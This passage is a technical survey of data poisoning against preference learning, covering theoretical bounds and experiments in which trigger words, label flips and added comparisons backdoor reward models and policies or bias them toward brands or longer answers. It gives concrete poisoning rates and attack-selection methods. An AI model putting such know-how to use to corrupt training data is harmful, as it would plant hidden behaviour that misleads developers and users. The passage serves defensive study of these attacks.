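Learning theorists studied deliberate errors long before RLHF, and their best-known result is a limit on what any learner can promise. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner that has to find a true rule for sorting cases into two classes. Each training example is corrupt with a fixed probability, and an adversary with unlimited computing power chooses what the corrupt examples contain. The adversary can even use cases that never occur in honest data, as a trigger does. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once the corrupted share reaches

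$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error below 10%, the corrupted share has to be less than 9.1%. More data doesn't help, and neither does a better algorithm.

The proof concentrates the corruption on the cases where two candidate rules disagree. These cases make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the honest data. If the corrupted share of all the data is $e$, honest examples of the disputed cases make up $(1-e)\varepsilon$ of what the learner sees. The adversary makes every corrupted example a disputed case with the opposite label. When $e = (1-e)\varepsilon$, which rearranges to the bound above, the corruption rate on the disputed cases reaches one half. The data then looks the same whichever rule is true, and the learner can only guess.

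Under adversarial noise, the error essentially cannot fall below the corrupted share of the data, while random flips impose no such limit at rates below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarises this contrast.

That floor is low when the corrupted share is tiny, and Kearns and Li also proved an upper bound on the error. If the learner picks from a finite list of rules and chooses one that disagrees with close to the fewest examples, its error stays below $\varepsilon$ as long as the corrupted share is under $\varepsilon/4$ and there is enough data. With 0.25% of examples corrupted, a learner could therefore hold its total error to about 1%.

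But the car maker accounts for only 0.4% of the data, so a model that gets every question about it wrong and everything else right has a total error of 0.4%, well within the guarantee. The theorem limits the total error but not where the errors fall. Kearns and Li point out that a learner may "ignore" very rare cases because they add so little to the error.

### When the adversary chooses the test case

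*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) redefines error for an adversary who sees the test case first, then corrupts a share $e$ of the training data to make the learner get that case wrong. Error becomes the probability that such an attack could succeed on a randomly drawn test case. The paper proves that when one of the candidate rules is perfect, the lowest achievable error is $d \cdot e$, up to a constant factor. The term $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination.

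The local rate may explain why $d$ appears. Suppose the 100,000 comparisons are divided into 250 topics of 400 each, and the model learns a separate ordering for each topic, so that $d$ is 250. A saboteur who can flip 250 comparisons can reverse the ordering of any one topic, but not of two. Every test case is therefore vulnerable and the targeted error is 100%, even though no single attack gets more than 0.4% of cases wrong. The product $d \cdot e$ is 0.625, which is close enough to the targeted error of 1 because the formula ignores constants.

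*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) draws a similar contrast for an adversary who corrupts one example in a thousand. Learning is still practical if the attack is untargeted, but the risk under a targeted attack can be close to 1. The guarantee is probably uninformative for large neural networks, because they can fit so many combinations of labels that $d \cdot e$ exceeds 1 even for a tiny $e$.

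Targeted corruption does more damage when honest raters disagree. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) covers the case where no rule fits the honest labels perfectly, as is normal with human preferences. For learners that use randomness, the smallest achievable increase in error is then proportional to $\sqrt{d \cdot e}$. If $d \cdot e$ is 1%, the square root is 10%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a topic with a 75% majority took fewer flips to reverse than one with a 90% majority.

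### How many added comparisons install a chosen policy

These theorems concern classifiers. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied preference learning directly and asked how many comparisons an attacker must add to make training produce the policy they want.

Their assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the whole setup, including the honest data, and can produce a pair of answers that differ in whatever way the attack requires. The models are also simple. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. The policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of an answer's probability is also a weighted sum of fixed features, plus a constant for each prompt. Training changes only the weights.

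For the route through a reward model, let $w$ be reward weights that would lead to the attacker's policy, $\|w\|$ their length, $n$ the number of honest comparisons, and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. For single answers to prompts, the attack needs at most about

$$\frac{\lambda\|w\|^2 + 2n\|w\|}{0.28}$$

comparisons, rounded up. To get a feel for this, set $\lambda$ and $\|w\|$ to 1. With no honest data, four comparisons are enough. With 100,000 honest comparisons, the formula gives about 718,000, seven times the size of the dataset.

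The first number applies to triggers. If a weight responds only to the trigger, the honest data effectively contains nothing that bears on it, so the number of comparisons needed depends on the penalty and the size of the change, not on $n$. This is only an approximation, since a triggered prompt has ordinary features too. The second number is an upper limit on what the best attack needs for any target policy, including one that contradicts the honest data everywhere. A narrow attack may need far less. Wu and colleagues reached a success rate close to 100% in one setting by flipping 0.3% of the labels.

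For DPO, Nika and colleagues proved a lower limit as well. Let $D$ be the distance between the weights of the attacker's policy and those of the starting policy. If the attacker's policy only has to be matched approximately, $D$ shrinks by a tolerance, ignored here. The attacker then needs at least about

$$\frac{\lambda D^2}{0.28} - n$$

comparisons. They compared this with the upper limit for reward models and concluded that the further the target is from the starting policy, the less susceptible DPO is relative to RLHF with a reward model.

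That conclusion probably doesn't help against narrow corruption. Unless $D$ is large, the lower limit is below zero and so rules nothing out. With $\lambda = 1$ and 100,000 honest comparisons, $D$ has to exceed 167. Reversing the preference about the car maker means moving the log-odds between two answers by about 2.6, which a distance of 1.3 can achieve under the paper's limit on feature sizes. Nika and colleagues acknowledge the condition but argue that it isn't restrictive, because attackers' policies usually differ a lot from the starting policy. A policy that changes on only one topic may not differ that much.

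### What a single flip does to DPO

Nika and colleagues left label flips to future work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies them for DPO, again with log-linear policies and an attacker who knows the features. It describes the earlier result as showing that an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the size of the dataset. That claim is stronger than the theorems support, since the bounds that grow with the dataset are upper bounds on the number an attacker needs.

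Its own analysis starts from the fact that, under this loss, a label for A and a label for B pull in opposite directions with strengths that add up to 1 at any score gap, like the 0.27 and 0.73 in the first Bradley-Terry example. Flipping a label therefore changes the pull by exactly 1 throughout training. With several features, flipping comparison $i$ changes the gradient by a fixed vector $\beta v_i$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers and $\beta$ is DPO's penalty strength.

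The effects of several flips therefore add up, which makes it possible to calculate how many flips a given change requires. Training stops where the upward and downward pulls on the score gap balance. In the car maker's case, a score gap of −0.41 means the model gives the fair answer a probability of 0.4. At that gap, the 360 honest labels for fair answers pull up with a strength of 360 × 0.6 = 216, and the 40 others pull down with a strength of 40 × 0.4 = 16. The net upward pull is 200, so holding the model there takes 200 flips of labels for fair answers. The 250 undirected flips had the same effect because 25 of them favored fair answers, and each of those cancelled one of the other 225.

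Let $g$ be the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's chosen weights. Its length $\|g\|$ measures how strongly the honest data pushes the model away from those weights, and the attacker needs at least $\|g\|/2\beta$ flips to counter it. If the change is confined to one small topic, mainly the comparisons on that topic contribute to $g$, so $\|g\|$ and the minimum number of flips are small.

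The direction of each flip matters as well as the number. Vectors that point the same way have a longer sum than vectors at right angles. If each flip has length 1 and the attacker has to cancel a gradient of length 20, the attacker needs 20 flips if they all point the same way and at least 400 if they are perpendicular to one another. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* uses this in a test that can prove that no set of $K$ flips will achieve a given target. If the test doesn't rule out an attack, the dataset isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the right combination of vectors may not exist. Deciding whether it does is computationally intractable in general.

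The paper's experiments on human preference data are small. In one, flipping 7 of 50 comparisons left the trained policy at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on honest labels. The researchers had built the target from a known set of seven flips, so they already knew that seven flips could succeed. The experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need for a change they actually wanted.

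In a later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the same researchers (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyse a version of DPO that discards the $K$ comparisons whose flips could have the largest effect. They prove a bound on how far any $K$ flips can then move the result from that of ordinary DPO on honest labels. The bound on the change in the average gradient grows roughly in proportion to $K/N$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset, so 250 flips among 100,000 comparisons can change the average gradient only very slightly.

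Yang and colleagues convert the change in the gradient into a change in the policy's weights by dividing it by the curvature of the loss in the flattest direction. They note that this curvature can be small. Curvature measures how strongly the data constrains a weight. If a topic has its own weight, only comparisons on that topic contribute to the curvature for that weight, which is therefore roughly proportional to $q$. The change in the gradient is proportional to $K/N$, which is $e$, so the change in the weight is roughly proportional to $e/q$, the local corruption rate.

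A penalty for moving away from the starting weights adds the same curvature in every direction, so it has the largest relative effect on rare topics, where the data supplies the least curvature. This helps protect those topics from a few false labels, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn from the few honest ones.

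## How few poisoned comparisons change a reward model

In the car maker example, 250 flips among 100,000 comparisons would in theory reverse the preference on one topic. Experiments on real reward models have produced narrow changes with similar rates of corruption. In one experiment, 212 corrupted comparisons made a reward model choose the wrong answer more than half the time when a trigger appeared. Broader changes, such as a general preference for longer answers, took thousands of corrupted comparisons.

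Most of the evidence comes from four experiments. Rando and Tramèr (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023) trained reward models to prefer harmful answers when the prompt contained a trigger word. Wu and colleagues flipped labels to raise or lower the score of one chosen answer. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (*Best-of-Venom*, 2024) added comparisons that favoured answers expressing a particular view of a named company or group. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*RLHFPoison*, 2023) flipped labels so that the reward model would favour longer answers.

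| Experiment | Corrupted comparisons | Overall accuracy, clean → poisoned | Effect on the target, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B model | 0.5% | 73.1% → 74.5% | Accuracy with trigger: 73.3% → 42.5% |
| Same | 5% | 73.1% → 74.4% | 73.3% → 28.2% |
| Same | 10% | 73.1% → 74.1% | 73.3% → 27.2% |
| Same, 13B model | 0.5% | 76.6% → 75.0% | 76.3% → 45.1% |
| Same, 13B model | 5% | 76.6% → 77.0% | 76.3% → 28.7% |
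| Same, 13B model | 10% | 76.6% → 75.2% | 76.3% → 28.4% |
| Same, 7B model, one topic only | 0.5% | 73.1% → 74.8% | 73.3% → 54.4% |
| Same, 7B model, one topic only | 1% | 73.1% → 73.6% | 73.3% → 36.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, language setting | 0.3% | "Minimal" loss, plotted only | Success rate: 100% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 4.6% added | 71.8% → 71.8% | Poisoned answer beats original preferred one: 22.2% → 87.8% |
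| Same, SHP | 1.0% added | 72.6% → 72.7% | 64.7% → 89.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 69.9% → 69.0% | Longer answer scores higher: 41.5% → 50.2% |

The last column mixes several measures, so its numbers are comparable only within an experiment. All of these language models date from 2023 or earlier and have between 3 and 13 billion parameters.

### A trigger word

Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who writes prompts and labels the answers. They used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, about 42,500 comparisons in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a random sample of these, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once as written and once with the trigger in every prompt.

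Corrupting 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, lowered the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts to 42.5%. The clean model orders only 73.3% of the triggered pairs correctly, so a model that reversed all of its choices would score 26.7%. The 212 comparisons therefore moved accuracy about two thirds of the way to a complete reversal. Corrupting 5% of comparisons moved it 97% of the way, which explains why doubling the rate to 10% added so little.

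Overall accuracy rose by 1.4 points at the 0.5% rate. The standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.9 points on a test of this size, so the rise is probably due to chance. The 13B model was roughly as vulnerable as the 7B one.

Every comparison with a triggered prompt was corrupted, but the 212 poisoned comparisons did not completely reverse the reward model's preference, presumably because the prompts' ordinary features still favoured the harmless answer.

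The poisoned models also became confident in the wrong answers. As the poisoning rate rose, the trigger increasingly reversed the model's preferences on the pairs it was most confident about without the trigger. In Wu's experiments, random flips only made the reward models less confident.

Rando and Tramèr also tried corrupting only prompts about a single harmful topic, murder, but tested on all topics. With 0.5% of the data corrupted, this was weaker than corrupting random prompts: the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts was 54.4%, compared with 42.5% for the random attack. At 1% it was stronger, at 36.3% compared with 42.3%, and by 4% the two were about equal. The change of order is weak evidence of a real difference, because the results give one number per setting and no error bars. More interestingly, a trigger learned almost entirely from prompts about murder also worked on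 other topics.

Six other trigger strings, one of them a single token long, gave similar results. Corrupting only the comparisons with the most harmful answers didn't clearly strengthen the attack, and at a 0.5% poisoning rate it worked slightly worse than choosing comparisons at random.

Before training the reward models, Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned the underlying language models on preferred answers from the same poisoned dataset. This may have helped the attack, because the corrupted data could affect the models twice. They state that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean, but the numbers in the table come from models trained on poisoned data at both stages.

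*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested the previously released 7B reward model that had 10% of its comparisons corrupted, and found that the trigger could also reverse its preferences between answers to factual questions. When the question was which US state produces the most peaches, the model scored California above Georgia, but adding the trigger reversed the order. The corrupted comparisons all came from harmlessness data, so the model may have learned something closer to "reverse the ordering" than "prefer harm". Because the test used an old model, it doesn't show whether newer models are as easy to corrupt.

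### One chosen answer

Wu and colleagues chose hard targets, promoting the answer that the clean model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest. When they promoted an answer, they measured the share of other answers that it outscored.

In the language experiment, LLaMA-7B was trained on harmlessness labels from a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion, and promotion moved the worst answer in the dataset to the top of the ranking.

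They attribute this to the dataset having relatively few distinct prompts and answers, so that many comparisons involve answers identical or very similar to the target. The local corruption rate around the target can therefore be high even though the overall poisoning rate is only 0.3%. Each flipped label also affects the scores of all the near-copies. If every answer in the dataset were different, 90 flips would presumably have less effect.

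The result comes from a single run, because training the language model was expensive, whereas the other experiments in the paper average five. Those other experiments were also less favourable to the attacker:

- In simulated robot control, flipping 10% of the labels gave a success rate of about 90% for promotion on one task, Hopper, but only just over 50% on two others. Since the target started at the bottom, 50% means that it rose to the middle of the ranking.
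- In Atari games, where the model sees only the screen, the best attack reached nearly 50% with 5% of labels flipped.
- With product reviews from Amazon, 1% of flips gave a success rate of 60% to 70%, and 5% gave 100%.

Demotion was often easier than promotion. On Hopper it succeeded nearly every time with 1% of labels flipped.

Percentages exaggerate the contrast between these settings because the datasets differ so much in size. The robot tasks had 1,250 training comparisons each, so 10% is 125 flips. The reviews had 4,500, so 5% is 225 flips. The language experiment used about 90. The language model still looks more vulnerable, since those 90 flips were mixed with far more honest comparisons, but the absolute numbers are not very far apart.

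The type of model also mattered. On the review data, the attack had to flip 10% of the labels to succeed every time against a simple linear reward model, but only 5% against a small neural network. The two models had almost the same test accuracy on clean data, 91.5% and 92.3%, but the neural network fitted all of its training labels, while the linear model fitted 92.3% of them. A model that can fit every label can presumably fit the false ones without losing much accuracy on the rest.

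### A named company or group

An advertiser would probably want to raise the scores of many answers, not just one. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make reward models favour any answer that mentioned a chosen name with a chosen sentiment. They used six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, each with a positive and a negative version. They tested all twelve combinations on two datasets, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), whose preferences are inferred from Reddit votes. This produced 24 reward models, each a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5.

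The attacker here added 2,000 comparisons to about 44,000 in HH-RLHF, and 3,500 to about 349,000 in SHP. In most of the added comparisons, an answer with the desired mention was labeled better than one that human annotators had rejected. The main test was harder because it compared a new answer containing the desired mention with the answer humans had preferred, a pairing that never occurred in training.

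On HH-RLHF, the share of such pairs on which the reward model chose the poisoned answer rose from 22.2% to 87.8%. On SHP, it rose from 64.7% to 89.8%. The attack accounts for only about 25 points of the SHP figure, because the clean SHP model already scored these machine-written answers above the ones from Reddit most of the time.

Length is a possible confounder on HH-RLHF, where a rule that always picked the longer answer would have chosen the poisoned one 76.8% of the time. The clean model chose the poisoned answer only 22.2% of the time, so length can't have been decisive for it. But the added comparisons may have taught the poisoned model to prefer longer answers as well as the name.

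To test how specific the effect was, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each name in the test answers with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola or BP for Shell. The poisoned models then chose these answers 63.8% of the time on HH-RLHF and 75.4% on SHP. They treat the drop as evidence that the models had learned the name itself, which seems right. But 63.8% is far above the clean model's 22.2% for the original names, so much of the effect probably spread to similar names. The simple model of the car maker and its rival predicts this spread when a reward model only partly separates two companies.

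Halving the number of corrupted comparisons on HH-RLHF to 1,000 barely reduced the reward model's preference for the poisoned answers, which it still chose 86.2% of the time. However, it made the model much worse at rejecting answers that mentioned Coca Cola with the wrong sentiment. Given a choice between such an answer and the original preferred answer, the model trained on 2,000 corrupted comparisons chose the original 78.7% of the time, compared with only 20.6% for the model trained on 1,000. A thousand comparisons therefore taught the reward model to favour mentions of Coca Cola, but not which opinion of it to favour.

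Results also varied by name and sentiment. On HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models chose the target answer 97.0% of the time for positive mentions of Coca Cola and 71.4% for negative ones. They also chose positive mentions more often on average, perhaps because the clean model rated them less poorly to begin with. Using a smaller FLAN-T5 reduced the average on HH-RLHF to 73.6% but made no real difference on SHP, so a smaller model doesn't reliably protect against the attack.

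### Longer answers

Length is a very different target from a trigger or a name, because almost every comparison contains some information about length. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on harmlessness labels from a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. Their method, RankPoison, selects labels that, when flipped, would favour longer responses while doing little damage to safety. They flipped 5% of the labels, or about 16,500 comparisons.

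The clean reward model scored the longer answer higher on 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so on 50.2% of them. The attack removed a mild preference for shorter answers and left the model roughly neutral. The attack took nearly 80 times as many corrupted comparisons as the smallest trigger attack. Safety accuracy, the usual measure for this dataset, fell from 69.9% to 69.0%.

The paper compares RankPoison with a baseline called "Random Flip", which flips randomly chosen labels, but only in comparisons where the preferred answer was the shorter one. Every flip therefore favours length, so the baseline is a less selective version of the same attack, not random label noise. It raised the length figure by 4.5 points, to 46.1%, and left safety accuracy unchanged at 69.9%. The flips raised the share of labels favouring the longer answer by five points, so the increase is about what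 one would expect if the reward model simply reflected the change in its labels.

A control with truly random flips would have been useful because, as Wu found, noise alone can make a reward model depend more on length. This effect is presumably small at a 5% flip rate, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the attack.

Wang and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models:

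| Reward model | Average answer length | Answers longer than the clean policy's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| Random Flip | 74 tokens | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 tokens | 73.1% | 9.9% |

A modest change in the reward model thus made the policy's answers about a third longer. GPT-4 rated the RankPoison policy's answers as helpful as the clean policy's 71% of the time, and more helpful somewhat more often than less helpful. With Random Flip, the share of harmful answers almost doubled even though the reward model's safety accuracy barely changed. A stronger preference for length in the reward model didn't always produce longer answers. Among reward models trained for different numbers of passes, the one trained for a single pass had the strongest preference for length but produced the policy with the shortest answers.

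Neither method made answers longer at a poisoning rate of 1%, and RankPoison needed a rate of at least 3% to do so. When Wang and colleagues turned off the part of RankPoison that protects safety, the 5% attack produced answers averaging 116 tokens, but 16.7% of answers were harmful. An attacker who wants longer answers without making them more harmful may therefore have to accept a smaller increase in length.

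The attack worked about as well on LLaMA-13B and on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where 74% and 69% of answers became longer, respectively. On OPT-6.7B, an older model, only 50% became longer. That policy was poor even without poisoning, since 41% of its answers were harmful after training on clean data.

Flipping comparisons at the same 5% rate had a much larger effect when the flips favoured exclamation marks, whose measured frequency in the policy's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Exclamation marks are presumably rare in the honest data, so few honest comparisons would counteract the flipped ones.

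In a final variant, the flips affected only questions beginning with "How". Unlike a made-up trigger word, such questions already occur in clean data, but they account for less than a quarter of the comparisons, so flipping 5% of the whole dataset corrupts more than 20% of the comparisons on "How" questions. On these questions, the reward model's preference for the longer answer rose from 32.9% to 64.8%, while on all other questions it moved only from 43.6% to 44.3%.

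Safety accuracy fell by almost 11 points on the "How" questions and rose slightly on the others, which would lower overall accuracy by less than 3 points. The policy distinguished the two groups less clearly, giving longer answers than the clean policy to 70% of the "How" questions and 54% of the others.

### A test on newer models

The closest newer counterpart is an experiment in *SAFER* (2025). Shi, Xie and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.2, a 2024 model family, on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They flipped the labels on some of the comparisons that most strongly rewarded safe behaviour and tested the resulting models on the safety and chat categories of RewardBench.

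With 0.5% of labels flipped, or about 510, the 3-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.9%, so its safety error rate more than doubled. Its chat accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.8%. With 5% flipped, safety accuracy was 75.1% and chat accuracy 90.5%. The 1-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with safety accuracy falling from 92.3% to 83.1% at the 0.5% rate.

Shi and colleagues also tested truly random flips, a control that the length experiment lacked. Flipping 5% of the labels this way left the larger model's safety accuracy at 93.9% and lowered its chat accuracy to 84.6%. A third method, which chose flips by the size of the reward model's score gap, was far less precise. At 5%, it lowered safety accuracy to 81.1% and chat accuracy to 54.5%, close to guessing. All three reward models were trained on the same number of wrong labels.

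The experiment supports the claim that newer models remain vulnerable to small amounts of targeted corruption, but it doesn't replicate any of the four older studies. It has no trigger and no named target, and "safety" isn't a narrow topic in a dataset of safety comparisons. Chat accuracy measures performance on a different kind of task from the one in the training data. Even at 5%, the reward models ordered most safety pairs correctly.

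### What makes the number vary

The number of poisoned comparisons an attack needs seems to depend largely on how much honest evidence there is against the change. No honest labels count against a made-up trigger, whereas an attack on length has to outweigh labels from the whole dataset. The exclamation mark result fits this pattern, and so does the success of the attack on "How" questions, where the flips were more concentrated.

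Dataset size also matters. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 corrupted comparisons to HH-RLHF and, in a separate test, the same number to SHP, which is eight times as large. The preference for the poisoned answers rose by 66 points on HH-RLHF and 14 points on SHP. This suggests that more honest data dilutes the attack, even when little of that data concerns the target. The comparison is rough because the SHP model's preference started at 64.7% and had less room to rise.

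An attacker needs to flip fewer labels when the answers are similar, because one flip affects many of them, and more labels when the goal is more specific. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* analyzes theoretically the minimum number of flips needed to produce a reward model that the attacker has specified. This number depends on the specified model, so there is no single poisoning rate below which a dataset is safe.

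The number of poisoned comparisons needed also depends on whether the attacker must change the finished policy or only the reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that DPO on data with 10% poisoned comparisons produced the attacker's desired answers only 30% of the time for one model and 7% for another.

The number of annotators an attack would need depends on how the developer divides the labelling. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators labelled the roughly 330,000 answer pairs in one open safety dataset. If they shared the work equally, each would have labelled 1.4% of the pairs. One annotator could then poison 0.3% of the dataset, while poisoning the 3% that RankPoison needed would take three. But Wang and colleagues let their attacker search the entire dataset for suitable labels, whereas a real annotator could flip only the labels assigned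 to them. In the robot and Atari experiments, Wu and colleagues found that attack success fell fairly slowly as the attacker's access to the data shrank.

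## Whether the effect reaches the finished language model

A corrupted reward model does not always produce a corrupted policy. In the trigger-word experiment, corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons made the reward model prefer harmful answers, but the policy stayed safe until about 5% were corrupted. Other experiments changed the policy by corrupting 1% or less, usually because the attacker had a simpler goal or could choose which comparisons to corrupt.

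### Why the policy has to produce the behaviour first

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own answers. A reward model may give high scores to hostile answers about the car maker, but those scores don't affect training if the policy never writes such an answer.

Suppose the reward model scores hostile answers 0.97 higher than fair ones, as it did after 250 labels for fair answers were flipped. According to the formula behind DPO, the best policy for this reward shifts the log-odds between two answers by the reward gap divided by the penalty strength $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a hostile answer rise by a factor of $e^{9.7}$, or about 16,000. A policy that started with one hostile answer in a thousand would then write them 94% of the time.

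But training has to reach that optimum by sampling. If $p$ is the current probability of a hostile answer and $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the average gradient on the log-odds of a hostile answer, ignoring the penalty, is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

At $p = 0.1\%$, this is about 250 times smaller than at $p = 50\%$. If the policy writes one answer to each of 400 prompts about the car maker at that rate, there is a two-thirds chance that none is hostile. At $p = 5\%$, it would write about 20 hostile answers, and each would make the next one more likely.

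DPO trains on answers already in the dataset, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the policy to produce the target behaviour. The policy still has to generalise from the corrupted comparisons to new prompts.

### A universal trigger, one topic and one answer

Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned 7-billion-parameter reward models to train policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers, scores them and updates the policy in small steps. They then collected the policies' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model.

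For both sizes, the trigger started to produce harmful answers at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons, and worked better at 10%. At 4%, the reward model already ranked about 70% of triggered pairs in the wrong order, so it was probably not the main obstacle to the attack.

Even the 5% figure depends on an assumption that favours the attacker. Rando and Tramèr reused the comparison prompts for PPO, so a 5% poisoning rate also put the trigger into 5% of the prompts used to train the policy. If a developer used fresh prompts, the trigger would be absent from that training, and the attack would presumably be much harder.

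The reward model did matter, though. When Rando and Tramèr trained policies on the same poisoned data using only supervised fine-tuning (imitation of the preferred answers), the trigger didn't work on unseen prompts, even at a 10% poisoning rate. They attribute the trigger's broad effect to reinforcement learning.

An attack on one harmful topic, murder, needed a corruption rate of only 3%. The resulting policy often gave harmful answers on that topic but rarely on others. This effect is narrower than the one on the reward model, where the trigger also worked on other topics. The difference fits the sampling argument, because the trigger appeared only in prompts about murder during the policy's training.

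Without the trigger, the average reward of the policies' answers stayed about the same as poisoning increased, but that reward measures harmlessness, not quality. In several published samples, both policies trained at the 10% rate answered harmful prompts without the trigger with only an ellipsis. A clean reward model can reasonably score that as harmless, but a developer reading the answers would notice the problem. Rando and Tramèr describe their training as brittle, and the unpoisoned policies often gave poor answers too.

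Wu and colleagues needed far less data to promote one randomly chosen answer. Before the attack, the policy produced it less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels, or about 300, raised this to 93%. Flipping 3% raised it to 93.5%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

The target was much simpler than Rando and Tramèr's universal trigger because the policy had to learn only one answer, whereas theirs had to learn to answer any harmful request whenever a certain word appeared. The many near-copies in the dataset also helped, as they had with the reward model. The result shows that an initially rare answer can become dominant, but it comes from one target and one training run.

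### Repeated best-of-N selection

The best-of-N method makes the sampling problem easy to see. The policy generates $N$ answers to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the answer that the reward model scores highest. Baumgärtner and colleagues used 32 answers per prompt and repeated the process three times with an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model.

If a share $p$ of the policy's answers mention Coca Cola favourably, the probability that at least one of 32 does so is $1-(1-p)^{32}$. This is 3% for $p = 0.1\%$, 28% for $p = 1\%$ and 82% for $p = 5.3\%$. The reward model must then rank that answer above all the others. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and that an answer mentioning Coca Cola beats a random other answer 82.8% of the time. If only one of the 32 answers mentions it, that answer ranks first about a quarter of the time. One round of selection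 can therefore raise a share of 3% to about 26%, and later rounds start from that higher share.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted a combination of name, sentiment and dataset as a success if the desired mentions became more common over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers after the third round. Of the 24 combinations, 18 succeeded. Positive mentions reached at least 95% for all six names on HH-RLHF and for four of the six on SHP. Negative mentions never became that common, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or less.

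They report two thresholds:

- The reward model had to prefer the poisoned answer to the original preferred one at least 82.8% of the time. There was one exception, negative mentions of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, where a preference of 71.4% was enough for the mentions to reach 11.2%.
- Every attack succeeded if the policy already produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its samples before the first round of selection.

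In these experiments, meeting the first threshold was close to necessary for success. Every case above the second, 5.3%, succeeded, but a case below it could still succeed. Both numbers come from the same 24 cases and one policy model, so they probably won't carry over exactly to other models.

Poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning also helped the attacker reach the second threshold. The poisoned answers that Baumgärtner and colleagues added made up 2.3% of the HH-RLHF examples and 5.1% of the SHP examples, so the policy was trained on the desired mentions before the reward model scored anything. An attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably need a name that the policy already mentions fairly often.

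A corrupted policy wasn't enough by itself either. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned policy's answers, it rarely chose the ones with the desired mentions in the early rounds, and did so often only once most of the answers contained them. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest using separate data sources for the reward model and supervised fine-tuning.

In the most successful cases, the policy mentioned the name in almost every answer, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it, which would make such a policy easy to spot.

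### Direct preference optimization

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report harmful behaviour after corrupting only 0.5% of the comparisons. They used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr, so 0.5% is again about 212 comparisons. Their trigger was meant to work on any topic. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each.

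The 0.5% figure applies only when the attacker selects comparisons with the help of a model already trained on the clean data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the Llama 2 policy's answers from 1 to 5, with these averages after five passes over the data:

| Poisoning rate | Comparisons chosen at random | Comparisons selected with a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
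| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

At 0.5%, random choice had no visible effect, but selection raised the score to about the level that random choice reached at 4%. Random choice had a smaller effect at 5% than at 4%, so differences of half a point may be partly chance. The number of passes also mattered. After two passes, the selected 0.5% scored only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for the random 0.5%.

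Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is much easier to poison than PPO. When the poisoned comparisons were chosen at random, however, DPO attacks needed about 4% of the data, close to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for PPO. Most of the apparent tenfold difference therefore comes from choosing which comparisons to poison. PPO may still be safer in one respect, since choosing the most harmful comparisons did not clearly help Rando and Tramèr's attack on the reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages, first a reward model and then a policy, protects PPO against such selection. The two studies selected comparisons differently, so this evidence is only suggestive.

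An outside attacker would also struggle to select the most useful comparisons, because they differed between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, while Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more corrupted data. Even when Pathmanathan and colleagues selected which comparisons to corrupt, they had to corrupt about 25% of them to get the same effect as corrupting 50% at random. This is to be expected when the attack targets harmlessness in general and every honest comparison in the dataset is about harmlessness. They also found that a smaller $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, made it more vulnerable.

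### PoisonBench

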